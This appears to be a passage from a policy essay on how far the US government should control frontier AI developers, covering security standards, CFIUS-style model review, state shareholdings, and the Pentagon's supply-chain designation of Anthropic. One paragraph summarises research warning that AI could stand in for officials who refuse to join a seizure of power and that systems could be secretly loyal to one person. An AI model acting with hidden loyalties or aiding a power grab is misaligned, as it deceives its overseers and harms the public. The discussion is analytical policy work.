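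Some writers think the government has too little power over AI developers. A developer outside both regimes can spend as little on security as its managers choose, even if its models could help someone attack a power grid. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should take responsibility for the security of leading developers rather than treat it as a private business decision. War on the Rocks (2025) argues that transparency rules cannot stop Chinese espionage or sabotage, and that prosecuting spies after a theft is too late.

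Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, examined seven systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They describe four options for AI:

- Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, with inspections, government attempts to break into their systems, and penalties up to suspension of operations.
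- The government could authorize developers to sell to federal agencies if they met its standards.
- An industry body could certify developers that chose to join.
- Developers could regulate themselves, with government help such as intelligence about threats and vetting of staff.

Authorization for federal sales most resembles a facility clearance, because a company accepts the rules in return for government business. Mitch and colleagues rate its security benefit as medium, since strict rules might lead developers to forgo federal sales. Anthropic's willingness to give up Pentagon work suggests that some would. Mandatory standards would cover every high-risk developer and offer the best protection against foreign governments, but they would also cost the industry the most.

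The study advises decision makers to choose among the options according to how dangerous they think AI is and how much they trust the market. If theft of a leading model could cause a catastrophe, mandatory standards seem best, because the harm would not depend on whether the developer had a federal contract or a foreign investor.

The Wall Street Journal opinion article *To Regulate AI, Follow the Cfius Model* supports a different approach, applying the CFIUS procedure to AI models. It praises President Trump for removing regulation but warns that advanced models already carry out cyberattacks and might soon help people build weapons. Under its proposal, a committee of agencies could examine each model before release, then clear it, set conditions or refer it to the President. Officials could fit the conditions to the model, and the developer could explain its technology without revealing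 it to competitors.

A group led by the US National Security Agency has already developed a similar framework, under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that the White House decided to keep the framework secret and finds no clear legal basis for it beyond government pressure. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that the public does not know which models it covers.

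CFIUS's methods are also riskier when applied to a model instead of an investment. A developer can usually replace an investor CFIUS objects to, but it could lose its customers if officials hold back its main model for six months. That risk would make it much harder to refuse an unrelated request from the government. Mandatory security standards would avoid some of this danger if the government published them and applied them to every developer above a set threshold.

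### Government shares in developers

The government could also become a part owner of an AI developer. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Supporters of similar stakes in AI developers can argue that the public would share in the profits and that officials would have a lasting relationship with the company. The government could state its interest openly, without needing a foreign investor to justify its involvement.

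Ordinary shares would give the government little control over an AI developer. Ten percent of Anthropic would have cost about $97 billion at its May 2026 valuation, and a trust would still have elected most of the board. At SpaceX, Elon Musk would still have had most of the votes. The Intel agreement gave the government no board seat and generally required it to vote with the company's board. To steer a developer, officials would need special consent rights, which they could write into a contract without buying any shares.

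Ownership would also give the government a financial reason to favor one developer. The government could be that company's shareholder, customer and regulator while also regulating its competitors. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* considers when a government might decide that a developer is too important to leave in private hands. Officials could gradually gain much of the control that a takeover would give them through security rules, purchasing terms and consent rights, with less public debate.

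### The danger of secret discretion

Others fear that the state already has too much discretion. Two law professors, Kristen Eichensehr and Cathy Hwang, argue in *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (2023) that the government treats a growing range of business deals as matters of national security. They suggest that these broader claims may make judges less willing to defer to the executive branch on national security, as courts traditionally have. Presidents made four CFIUS decisions in 2024 and 2025, and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis considers severe outcomes more prominent than at any time since the 2018 reform.

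Misuse of this power over AI developers could be far more serious than an unfair decision about a company sale. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders have always needed many people's cooperation to seize power, and that AI could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse. They warn about a small group having exclusive access to the best systems, and about systems secretly loyal to one person. Anthropic's two restrictions concerned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which are among the uses that would matter most in a seizure of power. Officials who could secretly choose a developer's directors or decide who had access to its models could remove people who might object.

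The counterargument is that a company's veto also concentrates power. Nobody elected Amodei, whereas the President answers to voters and Congress. Michael said Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to its restrictions, which would be a serious problem in the middle of a battle. The appeals court majority, quoted by Stanciuc, wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

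That reply justifies letting the Pentagon choose another supplier, which Judge Lin also accepted, but not punishing a company in its other business for refusing. Officials can keep control of military operations even if companies can decline government work without wider penalties. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling creates uncertainty for contractors generally.

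Anthropic told prospective investors in October that its public positions might lead to investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies have to list possible risks in IPO filings, so the warning is not evidence that officials have done all these things.

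### Companies the government cannot replace

The ownership tools may also be too weak to threaten anyone important. At SpaceX, for instance, an outside director could not outvote Musk. DCSA could take away the company's clearances, but the military needs its rockets and satellites. If Musk refused a request, officials might lose more from a confrontation than he would.

Staff shortages add to this weakness. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that CFIUS agencies have fewer resources and fewer experienced career officials to handle a busy caseload. Some of the same people also work on newer rules about American investment abroad, personal data and connected cars. A developer with good lawyers could often know its agreement better than the officials who monitor it.

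Anthropic's case suggests that AI models are easier to replace than rockets, which would make a government threat to leave a developer more credible. Roytburg reports that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models. That is the department's own figure, and it doesn't show how important those workflows were. The National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, so parts of the government still wanted the company's best technology.

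The state can have power over AI developers even if its ownership tools are weak. The June directive made Anthropic withdraw two models without changing its shareholders or board. When a modest tool fails, officials may turn to a harsher one that Congress wrote for another purpose, as Hegseth did with the supply chain laws.

### Comparing the safeguards

People who want more government power over developers and people who fear it could agree on some safeguards. The existing regimes differ a good deal:

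| Safeguard | FOCI mitigation | CFIUS review | Section 3252 designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published conditions | Templates are public, but signed agreements usually are not | The annual report lists only general types | The law states the tests, but officials can sometimes withhold their reasons |
| Notice to Congress | No general duty to report each agreement | Confidential notice of completed cases | Required, with a discussion of less intrusive measures |
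| Judicial review | Courts defer heavily on clearances | Courts cannot review the President's findings, but can hear due process claims | A court can set the designation aside |
| Fixed terms | An SSA lasts five years | Often none, though CFIUS reconsiders agreements every two years | None, and Anthropic's designation was permanent |

Notice to Congress did little in Anthropic's case. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, which did not discuss the less intrusive measures he had considered, and Congress did not ask for more information. But the legal duty to give reasons helped Anthropic later, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could see that the Pentagon had not met it.

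Judicial review was faster than the Jupiter case might suggest. Judge Lin blocked the California designation 17 days after Anthropic sued. But the appeals court left the other designation in place, so even a company with excellent lawyers got only partial relief. Much of the evidence of retaliation came from public posts by Trump and Hegseth. If officials had made similar threats in a CFIUS negotiation, Anthropic would have had its own emails and notes, but the public and other companies under the same pressure would probably have learned nothing.

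CFIUS could publish more without exposing companies' secrets. After a year or two, it could describe each condition and the type of risk behind it, leaving out names and technical details. For each condition on an AI developer, it could also tell Congress confidentially how the investor created that risk and why a milder measure would not work. A demand that a developer drop its ban on surveillance uses would be hard to explain in those terms. Giving each condition an expiry date would also help, because officials would have to justify it again under a later administration.

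The dispute also points to a safeguard missing from the table. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a section 3252 designation, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, did the assessment himself. DCSA has a similar conflict of interest because it is part of the department that buys the models. If Company A is negotiating a military contract, the officials negotiating with it should have no part in deciding whether its Gulf investor is a security risk.
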